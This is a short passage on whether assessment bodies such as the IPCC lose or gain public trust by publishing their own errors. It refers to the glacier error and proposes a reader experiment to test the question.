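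Nobody knows whether publishing errors loses more trust than it gains. The glacier error damaged trust in the IPCC after outsiders found it and the IPCC was slow to respond. This suggests that concealment is worse, but we don't know how the public would have reacted if the IPCC had announced the mistake itself. Assessment authors could test this cheaply by showing some readers an edition with the graded register at the front and others the same edition without it, then asking both groups how much they trust the findings. Until someone does, authors who publish their errors are accepting a political risk in order to find them.
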